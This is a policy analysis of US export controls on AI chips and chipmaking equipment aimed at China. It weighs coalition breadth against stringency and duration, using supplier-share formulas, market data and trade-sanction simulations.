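# AI chip export controls: how much depends on who joins, how long they last and how strict they are

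## The controls on AI chips and the question about them

Export controls on AI chips are government rules that forbid firms to sell certain advanced processors abroad or require a licence to do so. The United States has applied such rules to China since October 2022. It also restricts exports of the machines that make the chips, and the Netherlands and Japan do the same less strictly. The official reason is national security, since advanced AI has military uses, but the controls also help American AI companies stay ahead of Chinese ones.

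A government that wants tighter controls can persuade other supplier countries to join, keep the controls in place for longer, or make its own rules stricter and enforce them harder. Its diplomatic influence and exporters' patience are both limited, so it matters which of these most limits the target's access to computing power.

### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw 3D images for video games, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026). Training a large language model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers using a huge body of text. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which many chips can share. A single chip would need centuries to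 train a leading model and could not hold the model in its memory, so developers link thousands of chips.

Running a finished model also takes chips, because every answer requires computing. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked chips. The same article traces the 2022 controls to American officials' interest in "scaling laws", the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing to train them. If the pattern held, anyone without the chips would fall behind.

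Four kinds of firm have to cooperate to produce one of these chips. A designer, such as Nvidia or AMD in the United States or Huawei in China, designs the circuits and usually has another firm make the chip. A chip factory puts the design onto silicon; TSMC in Taiwan is the leader, and SMIC is the biggest in China. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Equipment makers supply the factories' machines. The most important is the Dutch firm ASML, the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip and cost over $100 million each. No single country is home to all of these firms, and the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more, according to an estimate from the consultancy Accenture cited in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority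 to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### The rules since 2022

The Netherlands imposed the first important restriction. From 2018 the United States urged the Dutch government to keep EUV machines from SMIC, and the Dutch blocked a sale that would otherwise have gone through in 2019. China has never received an EUV machine.

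On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, barred the sale of high-end AI chips to anyone in China and restricted chipmaking equipment. The chip rule covered only chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling to China. CSIS notes that BIS later conceded the modified chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

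In October 2023 BIS dropped its link-speed test and relied on processing power. Its main measure, total processing performance or TPP, multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. BIS also extended the rules to countries in the Middle East and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* (2026).

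By then, the other two countries that make advanced chipmaking tools had also announced new export controls. In June 2023 the Netherlands issued a regulation requiring export licences for equipment it had not controlled before, and Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment the same year.

On 2 December 2024 the United States added 140 companies to its Entity List, which names foreign firms that sellers may not supply without a licence. It also began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country, with easier terms for close partners. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before the rule was to take effect, that it would not enforce it.

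Policy on individual chips then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the H20, which the company had weakened to meet the 2023 limits, now needed a licence, and sales to China stopped. In July it reversed course and promised licences. In December 2025 President Trump cleared the H200, a much stronger chip, for sale to China in return for a 25% fee to the government. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews such sales case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. By May BIS had approved 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips for Chinese firms, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But a Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped them.

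The largest change under Trump, which came into force on 19 November 2026, restricts the renting of computing power. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules because the seller ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia, by renting them, that it could not buy at home. Now a supplier needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, if it knows that the centre will provide companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country with more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Advanced chips already needed a licence for roughly 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule adds Indonesia,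 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

In early December 2026 Congress was close to tightening the controls. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* (2026) that three bills had won the consent of the last committee chairman they needed to enter the annual defence bill, though none was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H200. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a tracking mechanism, and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment from allied countries.

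### Breadth, stringency and duration

Coalition breadth is the share of the world's supply that lies under governments with comparable controls. The Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023 increased it. Before them, a Chinese factory that could not buy an American tool could look for a similar one in Japan or the Netherlands. The number of countries is only a rough measure of breadth. The Netherlands alone is enough for EUV machines, since it has the only supplier. Dozens of governments belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the current international forum for controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, but they do not amount to a coalition against China. Russia is a member, every addition to the control lists needs unanimity, and the founding document forbids measures against any particular state.

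Stringency is how much the rules forbid and how firmly officials apply them. BIS raised stringency when it rewrote the chip limits in October 2023, because the same country still controlled the same kind of product but fewer chips fell outside the limits. A rule can also stay strict on paper but be loose in practice. US prosecutors have charged employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, with routing $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* (2026) describes how the smugglers allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and removed labels with a hairdryer.

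Duration is how long comparable controls stay in force before a government relaxes or abandons them. The Dutch ban on EUV sales to China has been in force since 2019. The near-total ban on H200-class chips lasted a little over three years from October 2022. This difference accounts for some of the support for the December 2026 bills. An opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (2026), points out that a statute would prevent a president from trading the controls away in a negotiation.

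The definitions of strictness and duration overlap, because a control lasts only until someone loosens it. Licensing the H200 made the rules less strict and also shortened their duration, so an analyst can fairly count it under either heading.

### How one country can imitate a coalition

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls also apply to an item made abroad if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if the plant that made it uses equipment that is itself such a product.

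Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip designed by a company in a third country, and a dealer in Singapore wants to sell it to a buyer in Shenzhen. No American firm takes part, and the chip never enters the United States. If the chip's performance is above the limit, the dealer still needs a licence from the US government, because the factory used American machines to make it. A foreign firm that ignores this requirement risks penalties and, worse for a chip factory, losing its supply of American machines.

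BIS has widened the rule several times. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese firms were getting controlled American equipment and spare parts without a licence, through partners with headquarters abroad. The December 2024 version covers foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin chip. A chip counts as US-origin if American machines made it, which in effect includes every chip. The rule exempts equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and a number of other partners. For AI chips themselves, it applies to shipments to any destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) stresses that the November 2026 changes kept this worldwide scope. No allied country has a meaningful equivalent rule.

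This rule lets the United States bring foreign supply under its controls without the consent of foreign governments, but only while foreign firms depend on American inputs. It also gives those firms a reason to stop using them. Customs officers and inspectors abroad still answer to their own governments, which may have little interest in enforcing the rule. And when Washington licenses a chip that it controls this way, the restriction ends everywhere at once, whereas if several governments each controlled the chip, the other controls would remain after one government relented.

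The rule is hard to classify when comparing breadth with stringency. It is formally a stricter American rule, because it adds no government to the coalition, but it does what a larger coalition would do. A result credited to the strictness of American rules may therefore come from bringing foreign supply under control.

### Four meanings of "effective"

People who say that the controls work, or that they have failed, are often talking about different things.

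The narrowest test of the controls is whether China obtains fewer chips. Counting only the chips inside China can overstate the controls' success, because computing power is what matters and Chinese developers can rent it abroad. If a customer in Shenzhen rents an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data centre, that count leaves the chip out even though a Chinese developer can use it.

Another test is cost, and by that measure the controls on equipment have clearly had an effect. SMIC has no EUV machines and makes AI processors with older tools pushed to their limit. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of its chips are usable, against the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). At those rates, the silicon and processing for each usable chip cost twice as much, and the extra steps that the older tools require add to that.

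The controls have also delayed China's own chip industry. AI Frontiers argues that with EUV machines SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, whereas in 2025 China was still a marginal producer. This is a judgement about what would have happened, and it assumes large state investment that nobody can observe. It also leaves out Chinese toolmakers, which have gained from the same controls. Their share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate from the broker Bernstein reported in the Hindustan Times. So the controls on equipment have raised costs and held back China's chip factories, but they have probably also sped up the growth of firms that may one day replace ASML.

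The most ambitious meaning is a lasting lead in AI or in military power, and by this measure the controls have had the least visible success. In July 2025 AI Frontiers judged that American and Chinese models were fairly evenly matched on benchmarks, and that the controls had not seriously slowed Chinese progress in model quality. Strong Chinese models may mean that chips matter less than officials thought, or that the chips reached Chinese developers anyway. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia H800s, reduced-performance chips that the United States did not restrict until October 2023, and an analyst at the research firm Omdia told AFP in December 2026 that Chinese developers were still training on cutting-edge Nvidia chips.

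The first of these tests best fits a question about access, if it measures computing power rather than the number of chips. The others also matter because a control that cuts access this year may have little effect on cost or delay, or may make access easier in ten years by creating a Chinese supplier.

### The claim and its rival

The claim under test is that a government gains more by bringing in another important supplier, or by keeping moderate controls for many years, than by tightening its own rules. The argument starts with backfill, which is when outside suppliers replace the sales that a control has stopped. If a foreign rival sells a similar product, a stricter rule at home shifts the sale to that rival without denying the target anything.

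US policy has long recognized that export controls work better when other supplier countries join them. By 1969, Congress required presidents to consider whether a product was available elsewhere before controlling it, according to Christopher Casey's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Congressional Research Service, 2023). In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the present rules, Congress declared that "[e]xport controls that are multilateral are most effective". Soon after October 2022, an American official told Reuters that the unilateral chip controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". This suggests that the importance of other countries' participation depends on how long the controls last. A country acting alone may be able to restrict supply for a year or two, while its competitors are still building up.

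The rival claim is that the controls' effect depends mainly on strict, well-enforced American rules. Its supporters can accept the argument about backfill but reply that hardly anyone else can supply the best AI chips, because American firms design them and the foreign direct product rule covers the factories abroad. On this view, China has obtained chips and computing power through smuggling, rented data centres and licences granted by Washington, and a larger coalition would have stopped little of this.

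*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, at home or by renting. It estimates that robust enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. No new country would have to adopt controls, though the governments where the smuggling and renting take place could make enforcement easier or harder. The estimates come from a model, and those for later years depend heavily on how fast China's own chip production grows. By 2030 the American advantage is 17 times if that production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast.

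That last range also bears on duration. Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that the controls often strengthen China's self-reliance and research, which makes the controls' long-term effect doubtful. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long said much the same, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. If they are right, each further year of control denies China some chips but also gives Chinese firms another year in a protected home market. Duration could then count for less than the first claim implies, or even count against it.

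If breadth and duration matter most, the computing power that reaches the target should come mainly from suppliers outside the controls or arrive after a government has lifted them. If stringency matters most, it should come mainly through gaps in rules still in force, which better drafting or more inspectors could have closed.

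## Supply concentration and the supplier left outside

A coalition that covers 90% of the world's supply of an input gets much less than 90% of the effect of a complete one. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains why. It gives the clearest reason for putting broad membership ahead of strict controls, and it helps identify the products for which strictness should come first.

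### What a buyer loses with its supplier

Clayton and colleagues model a dominant country, which they call a hegemon, that threatens to cut foreign firms off from its goods or services unless they do as it asks. A firm can comply and keep buying, or refuse and make do with other suppliers. It refuses if it would lose more by complying than by being cut off. The hegemon can therefore demand at most what the firm would lose without the hegemon's supplies, and the economists use this loss to measure the hegemon's power.

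Washington restricts AI chips mainly to keep them from China, not to trade access for concessions. The theory is still useful because the buyer's loss from a cutoff, whether threatened or actual, depends on how well it can manage with the supplies that remain.

That loss is far from proportional to the share of supply the hegemon controls. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, compare control of 95% of an input with control of 85%. At 95% the buyer has almost no other supplier, while at 85% it has real options and the hegemon's leverage falls quickly. They claim that an alternative provider with even 10% of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the coercion. Most of the damage to the hegemon comes as the alternative grows from 1% to 10%, and further growth matters less and less.

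The 10% figure comes from a model of financial services. The United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country buys from abroad. With the economists' parameters for finance, a fall in control from 99% to 90% removes between half and three-fifths of the target's loss but still leaves a substantial one.

Their historical example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after its 2014 invasion of Crimea. They think this helps explain why the financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a muted effect. But as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) point out in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Russia also had large buyers for its oil and gas in China and India. It is hard to tell from this one case how much the payment systems contributed.

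### The arithmetic of a partial coalition

A standard model of demand gives the same result, and it also lets the strictness of the controls vary. Suppose a buyer needs some input, and several suppliers sell versions of it that are similar but not identical. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the buyer switches between them. If one version becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, the buyer's purchases of it fall by about σ% relative to the other. In this model the cost of a unit of the input is

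P = (a₁·p₁^(1−σ) + a₂·p₂^(1−σ) + …)^(1/(1−σ))

where each p is a supplier's price and each a is a weight for how much the buyer values that supplier's version. Each term in the brackets, as a fraction of their sum, is the share of the buyer's spending that goes to that supplier.

Now let the coalition's suppliers have a combined share ω, and let the controls multiply their prices by τ. The coalition's terms in the brackets are then τ^(1−σ) times their old size, and the outsiders' terms do not change. Dividing the new cost by the old one gives the factor by which the buyer's cost rises:

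P′/P = (1 − ω + ω·τ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

A control that lets some goods through raises their price through licences, delays or smugglers' margins. Under a total ban, τ is infinite. If σ is greater than 1, the term containing τ then disappears and the factor becomes (1 − ω)^(1/(1−σ)).

The table gives the results for σ = 5. They illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real chip or machine.

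| What the controls do to coalition prices | Coalition has 50% of supply | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise them by 25% | 1.09 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Double them | 1.17 | 1.59 | 1.93 |
| Total ban | 1.19 | 1.78 | 3.16 |

If the coalition controls half the supply, replacing a rule that doubles prices with a total ban adds only 2 percentage points to the buyer's costs. The same change adds 19 points when the coalition controls 90%, and more than 120 points when it controls 99%. Tightening a rule that already raises prices substantially therefore has little effect unless the coalition controls nearly all the supply.

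This happens because the buyer has two ways to limit the rise in its costs. It can keep buying exactly what it bought before at the higher price, so its costs can never rise by more than the factor τ. Or it can buy only from outsiders, which would cost it as much as a total ban. With half the supply outside the coalition, buying only from outsiders costs 19% more, so no rule can raise the buyer's costs by more than that. With 1% outside, buying only from outsiders is so expensive that the buyer would rather pay smugglers or wait for licences, and how much it pays depends on how strict the rule is.

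Broadening the coalition also adds little when the rule is mild. In the top row of the table, expanding from 90% to 99% of supply adds only 4 points, because the buyer hardly needs an outside supplier. Under a total ban, the same expansion multiplies costs by 1.78, the same factor as the first 90% of coverage.

Clayton and colleagues write a total ban's effect on the price of foreign inputs as (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ−1)), which is equivalent to the expression above. Their formula has no partial price increase, and they use τ instead for the "wedges" by which governments tax, subsidise or restrict purchases. Their ω is also the coalition's share of what the target buys from abroad, and domestic supply enters separately.

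This last point matters for a country with an industry of its own. Let Ω be the share of the buyer's spending that goes to foreign suppliers, and ς the elasticity of substitution between domestic and foreign versions. The factor for a total ban is then

(1 − Ω + Ω·(1 − ω)^((ς−1)/(σ−1)))^(1/(1−ς))

Suppose foreign firms have three-quarters of the market, roughly their share of chipmaking equipment sales in China on the Bernstein estimate. σ is still 5, and ς is half of σ, as in Clayton and colleagues, because domestic products tend to be worse substitutes. A ban by suppliers of 99% of the foreign goods then multiplies costs by 1.89, compared with 3.16 without domestic firms. Even if every foreign supplier joins, the factor is only 2.52, because buyers can still turn to domestic firms.

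The results also depend heavily on σ, which the economists call notoriously difficult to estimate. They use 6 for a broad category of goods and non-financial services and 1.78 for finance, but neither figure describes AI chips. If σ is 2, so that the outsiders' products are poor substitutes, a coalition with half the supply multiplies the buyer's costs by 1.33 when it doubles its prices and by 2 when it bans sales. Strictness then matters a good deal even though half the supply is outside the coalition. The advantage of a broad coalition over a strict one therefore depends partly on whether the outside supplier's products are good enough to replace those the controls block.

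### What the formula leaves out

Smuggling makes a ban less strict in practice. If smugglers could deliver any quantity of banned goods at twice the old price, a total ban would have the same effect as a rule that doubles prices. With 99% coverage, the cost factor would fall from 3.16 to 1.93. With 50% coverage, it would hardly change, since the buyer could already get most of what it needed legally. Enforcement therefore matters most when a coalition controls almost all the supply. Real smugglers cannot deliver any quantity, and their prices rise when buyers want more, so the true effect lies between the cases of no smuggling and unlimited smuggling.

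A more serious omission is the outsider's capacity. If a coalition with 90% of supply bans all sales and the buyer keeps its total spending the same, the buyer must purchase ten times as much from the outsider as before. The formula assumes that the outsider can deliver this at an unchanged price. A payment company might come close, but a chip factory already running at full capacity can't, and a new one takes years to build and equip. Clayton and colleagues say that their calculation is for the medium run, when buyers have had time to find substitutes. They also treat the target as too small to affect world prices, which isn't true of China because it buys so many chips and machines.

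So a coalition with 90% of supply probably does more harm in the first years of a ban than the table suggests, but the effect weakens as the outside supplier expands.

New firms can also enter the market. An entrant that reduces the coalition's share from 99% to 90% cuts the effect of a total ban from 3.16 to 1.78, even if no government changes its rules. The most likely entrants are Chinese firms.

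The formula accounts only partly for differences in quality. It gives a weaker product a lower weight, so buyers choose less of it, but still lets them make up for poor quality with quantity. That is reasonable for some AI work, since developers can link more slower chips and pay for the extra electricity. It is less reasonable for lithography, as SMIC's high share of unusable chips suggests. Where quantity can't replace quality, a ban does more harm than the formula predicts, and a small outsider with an inferior product gives the target less relief.

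### Who supplies each stage

The formula is useful only if we know roughly who sells what. The table covers five stages of production. Etching tools remove material from a silicon wafer, and deposition tools add thin layers to it. A factory repeats both steps many times to build a chip.

| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | Their home countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
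| Leading-edge manufacture | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (50%), Samsung (33%), Micron (18%) | South Korea, United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (100%) | Netherlands |
| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | United States, Japan, Netherlands |

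For chip design, the research group Epoch AI tracks flagship chip sales at six companies: the four in the table and two Chinese ones, Huawei and Cambricon. None is from a third country. Most of the six do not disclose their chip sales, so their exact market shares are estimates, often with a wide margin of error, and are much less certain than their nationalities.

TSMC took a record 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover every kind of chip that contract chipmakers produce, including many simple, cheap ones, so they understate TSMC's position in AI chips. No other contract chipmaker has competitive volume at TSMC's most advanced processes,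 according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also says that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips.

Intel and Samsung are challenging TSMC. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had chips from their newest generation of processes, which the industry calls 2-nanometre, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. Those chips were for laptops and phones, and they do not show that either company can make AI processors in volume. If Intel or Samsung succeeds in doing so, Taiwan's share will fall, but the new supply will come from the United States or one of its allies.

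The memory shares in the table are shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and add up to 101% because of rounding. South Korea's two companies together had 83%, up from 79% a year earlier. The table lists no Chinese supplier. But high-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and China's CXMT has 10% of the DRAM market, up from 4% a year earlier. If CXMT also gains a share of the high-bandwidth memory market, a chokepoint that two countries now hold will have a supplier in China, the country the controls target.

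Supply is most concentrated in extreme ultraviolet lithography, where one firm in one country, ASML, sells all the machines. Even so, Clayton and colleagues observe that withholding them is a powerful threat only as long as China can neither buy nor build a close substitute.

Etching and deposition are much less concentrated. Applied Materials and Lam Research are American, Tokyo Electron is Japanese and ASM International is Dutch, and the leader varies with the kind of tool. South Korea has smaller makers, and China has Naura and AMEC. Companies in several countries sell machines that do broadly the same job, although a factory can't switch quickly because engineers have to retune the process around the new tool.

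### Why the number of members misleads

High-bandwidth memory shows how much one country can matter. The estimates here use world market shares as a rough guide to what China would buy, and keep σ at 5. A total ban by the United States alone would remove only Micron and raise the buyer's costs by about 5%. A ban by South Korea alone would raise them by a little over 50%. If both countries took part, no established foreign supplier would be left. Adding forty countries that make no high-bandwidth memory would not change the supply, though some of them might help to catch smugglers.

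The value of a new member also depends on who has already joined. Suppose four countries each have a quarter of the supply and adopt total bans one after another. The buyer's costs rise by a total of 7% after the first ban, 19% after the second and 41% after the third. The fourth ban leaves the buyer with no legal source, so the last country to join adds more than the other three combined.

This gives the last holdout a strong bargaining position, because the others' sacrifices achieve little without it. It also makes a complete coalition fragile, because any one member can undo most of the effect by leaving. Clayton and colleagues make a similar point about finance. Their American coalition already includes most rich democracies, but they argue that adding Singapore would considerably increase the coalition's power, because Singapore is one of the few large financial centres outside it.

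A supplier's government does not always have to join. If Washington wants to stop sales of lithography machines to China, it can press the Dutch government to impose controls or put pressure on ASML directly (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger 2026, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*). Going through the government lets Washington use its leverage over other Dutch industries. A company that stops selling under American pressure reduces the outside supply just as a Dutch law would, but that reduction would not appear on a list of member governments.

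The relevant market share covers only products the buyer could substitute for one another. Shares of broader categories can mislead in either direction. TSMC has 72.5% of all contract chipmaking, but most of the remaining capacity could not make a leading AI chip, so that figure understates the harm a ban by Taiwan would do. A country may also dominate chipmaking equipment as a whole while a foreign rival sells a good version of one particular tool, in which case the country's overall share overstates the harm from withholding that tool.

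### Chips and the machines that make them

For AI chips, the coalition is already close to complete, because American controls cover American designs and, through the foreign direct product rule, the factories abroad. The alternative suppliers are Chinese companies such as Huawei, which the United States cannot recruit. By the arithmetic above, how strict the American rules are and how well they are enforced should determine how much computing power China gets.

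Chipmaking equipment differs from chips because firms in several countries make much of it. The effect of controls on etching tools depends most on whether Japan, the home of Tokyo Electron, adopts a rule like the American one. For tools that Dutch firms also make, the Netherlands has to join too. Once every important supplier country has joined, the remaining sales should depend on how strict the rules are, as they do for chips.

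Extreme ultraviolet machines combine both situations, because the Netherlands controls the supply but the United States most wanted the controls. Washington needed the Dutch government to join, which it did in 2019 by blocking the sale to SMIC. Since then, China's access has depended on how firmly the Dutch keep to that decision.

The foreign direct product rule can bring foreign-made products under US export controls. If a Japanese tool contains American chips, the US could in principle restrict its export as it does for a Taiwanese processor. But the rule exempts equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, so for now the Japanese and Dutch governments largely decide whether to restrict those exports.

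The theory therefore predicts that stringency decides the outcome where one country holds the chokepoint and already restricts it, and that breadth decides the outcome where several countries hold it. This prediction can be tested against the record since 2022. If American equipment controls had sharply reduced China's total supply of comparable tools before Japan and the Netherlands acted, breadth would matter less than the arithmetic implies. If China had replaced its lost Nvidia chips mainly with chips designed in third countries, it would be wrong to treat the United States as the holder of the chip chokepoint.

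## What simulations find when breadth and stringency are varied

The supplier-share formula covers one input and holds everything else constant. A real ban also changes wages, the prices of other goods and the target's trade with countries that didn't join the ban. Economists simulate the world economy to trace these effects, and other researchers have built games in which the United States and China respond to each other over time.

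Searches found no simulation that models AI chips and varies breadth, duration and stringency together. Anyone who cites simulations to show that breadth and duration matter more than stringency for chips is therefore relying on models of other sanctions, and the most useful of those leaves out duration.

*Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) simulates the sanctions that 36 countries imposed on Iran in 2012 over its nuclear programme and those that 37 countries imposed on Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. It then calculates how much more damage a larger coalition or harsher measures would have done.

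### How the trade model works

The model divides the world into 141 countries and regions, each with 65 industries. Every industry makes a large range of products from labour and from other industries' output, and buyers get each product from whichever country can deliver it most cheaply. The delivered price is the cost of production multiplied by a trade-cost factor, κ, which covers tariffs, transport and every other obstacle. Productivity varies at random from product to product, so even an expensive country is the cheapest source of something. These assumptions give the share of country d's spending in an industry that goes to suppliers in country o:

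share = λₒ·(cₒ·κₒd)^(−θ) / Σₕ λₕ·(cₕ·κₕd)^(−θ)

Here c is the cost of labour and materials, λ is the country's general productivity in that industry, and θ measures how readily buyers switch. The denominator sums the same term over every possible supplier h, including domestic ones. Suppose a supplier has half a market and θ is 4 (which corresponds to σ = 5 in the supplier-share formula). If sanctions raise that supplier's κ by 25% and nothing else changes, its share falls from 50% to 29%.

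Then the rest of the economy adjusts. If the target sells less abroad, its wages fall, its goods become cheaper and it wins back some customers. Its factories pay more for imported parts, which raises the price of their products. The computer repeats the calculation until supply matches demand in every market. The "welfare loss" is the percentage fall in what the target's households can afford compared with before.

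Chowdhry and colleagues estimate the increase in κ from trade records for 2000 to 2019. They compare a sanctioning country's trade with Iran against a prediction based on how much the two usually traded and how much each was trading with everyone else, and attribute the shortfall to the sanctions. For exports of goods to Iran, the estimated coefficient is −0.34, which means a fall of about 29%. (The paper's text gives 40.5%, apparently because of a sign error.) With θ at 4, a 9% rise in trade costs would have the same effect. The simulations use separate estimates for individual industries.

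The model measures stringency by how much trade fell rather than by what the regulations required, so it counts some of the effect of weak enforcement. But goods that reach Iran through a dealer in Dubai may be recorded as trade with the United Arab Emirates, and the estimate then exaggerates what Iran lost. The Russian estimates also include Russia's retaliation. The steepest increases in the cost of exporting to Russia, up to 311%, were for food and farm goods, and they reflect Russia's ban on food from the sanctioning countries.

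### Universal membership against a full embargo

After simulating the sanctions as they were, Chowdhry and colleagues expand them in two ways, first separately and then together. In a "horizontal" expansion, every country adopts the existing measures. In a "vertical" expansion, the existing members stop all trade with the target. The last scenario combines the two, which leaves the target with no foreign trade. The table gives the target's welfare loss in each case.

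| Target and measures | Actual coalition | Every country |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, actual measures | 1.90% | 4.88% |
| Iran, full embargo | 4.04% | 13.20% |
| Russia, actual measures | 1.44% | 2.49% |
| Russia, full embargo | 8.81% | 15.24% |

Universal membership would have increased Iran's loss more than an embargo by the existing coalition, while for Russia an embargo would have added far more. The coalition against Iran achieved 38.9% of the loss that was possible with every country joined, and 47% of the loss that its own members could have caused with an embargo. Universal membership would therefore have multiplied Iran's loss by about 2.6, and an embargo would have multiplied it by 2.1. For Russia the percentages were 57.8% and 16.3%, which give multiples of 1.7 for universal membership and 6.1 for an embargo.

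The order reverses because the two coalitions already differed in strictness and membership. The measures against Iran included an oil embargo, a ban on dealings with its central bank and exclusion from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions, but large trading partners such as China and India stayed out. The 2014 measures against Russia largely spared natural gas, touched oil mainly through exploration for future production, and exempted medicines, clothing and household electronics. Membership was less of a problem there, since the European Union alone accounted for 78% of the loss imposed on Russia, compared with 44% for Iran.

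The Russian result is also more certain than the Iranian one. The estimate of 1.44% has a standard error of 0.29 percentage points, so the multiple for an embargo could plausibly be from about 4 to 10, still well above 1.7. For Iran, the 4.88% loss under universal membership has a standard error of 0.45 percentage points, and the embargo figure of 4.04% is slightly less than two standard errors away. Even in the case that favours breadth, then, there is only fairly weak evidence that universal membership would have caused a larger loss than an embargo.

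Comparing extremes is also a problem because persuading every government to join and persuading existing members to stop all trade are both close to impossible, and nothing suggests they are equally difficult. A government with limited diplomatic influence needs to know how much its next step would add, but the four scenarios include no partial measures.

The simulations do show how breadth and strictness interact. With the measures of 2014, universal membership adds about 1 percentage point to Russia's loss, but under an embargo it adds more than 6. For Iran, it adds 3 points with the actual measures and 9 under an embargo. Likewise, an embargo adds 2 points to Iran's loss if only the actual coalition imposes it and 8 if every country does. As in the supplier-share arithmetic, expanding both does more damage than the sum of expanding each alone, so there is no fixed answer to which matters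 more.

### Which countries would have added most

A member's sanctions do more damage when others are already taking part. On average, a country that joined last imposed 20% more loss on Iran, and 12% more on Russia, than it would have imposed alone. The increase is much smaller than in the example of four equal suppliers with total bans, where the last to join added more than the other three combined. In the trade model, many of the measures only raise costs and many more countries remain outside, so the last member cuts off a much smaller share of the target's remaining trade.

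The target's loss depends heavily on who joins. China's participation would have increased Iran's loss from 1.90% to 3.33%, or by about 75%, and Russia's from 1.44% to 1.76%, or by about 22%. China alone accounts for nearly half of the increase in Iran's loss from adding every country in the world. India would have had the next largest effect, adding 0.35 percentage points to Iran's loss, compared with China's 1.43. Most countries would have added hardly anything.

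Chowdhry and colleagues also build a hypothetical coalition one country at a time, always choosing the country that does the most damage to the target for each dollar the coalition loses. Ten countries chosen this way, including Russia and China, would match the damage that the actual 36 did to Iran. Matching the damage to Russia would take 43 countries, more than the 37 that took part, because the procedure selects for low cost to the members rather than a small coalition.

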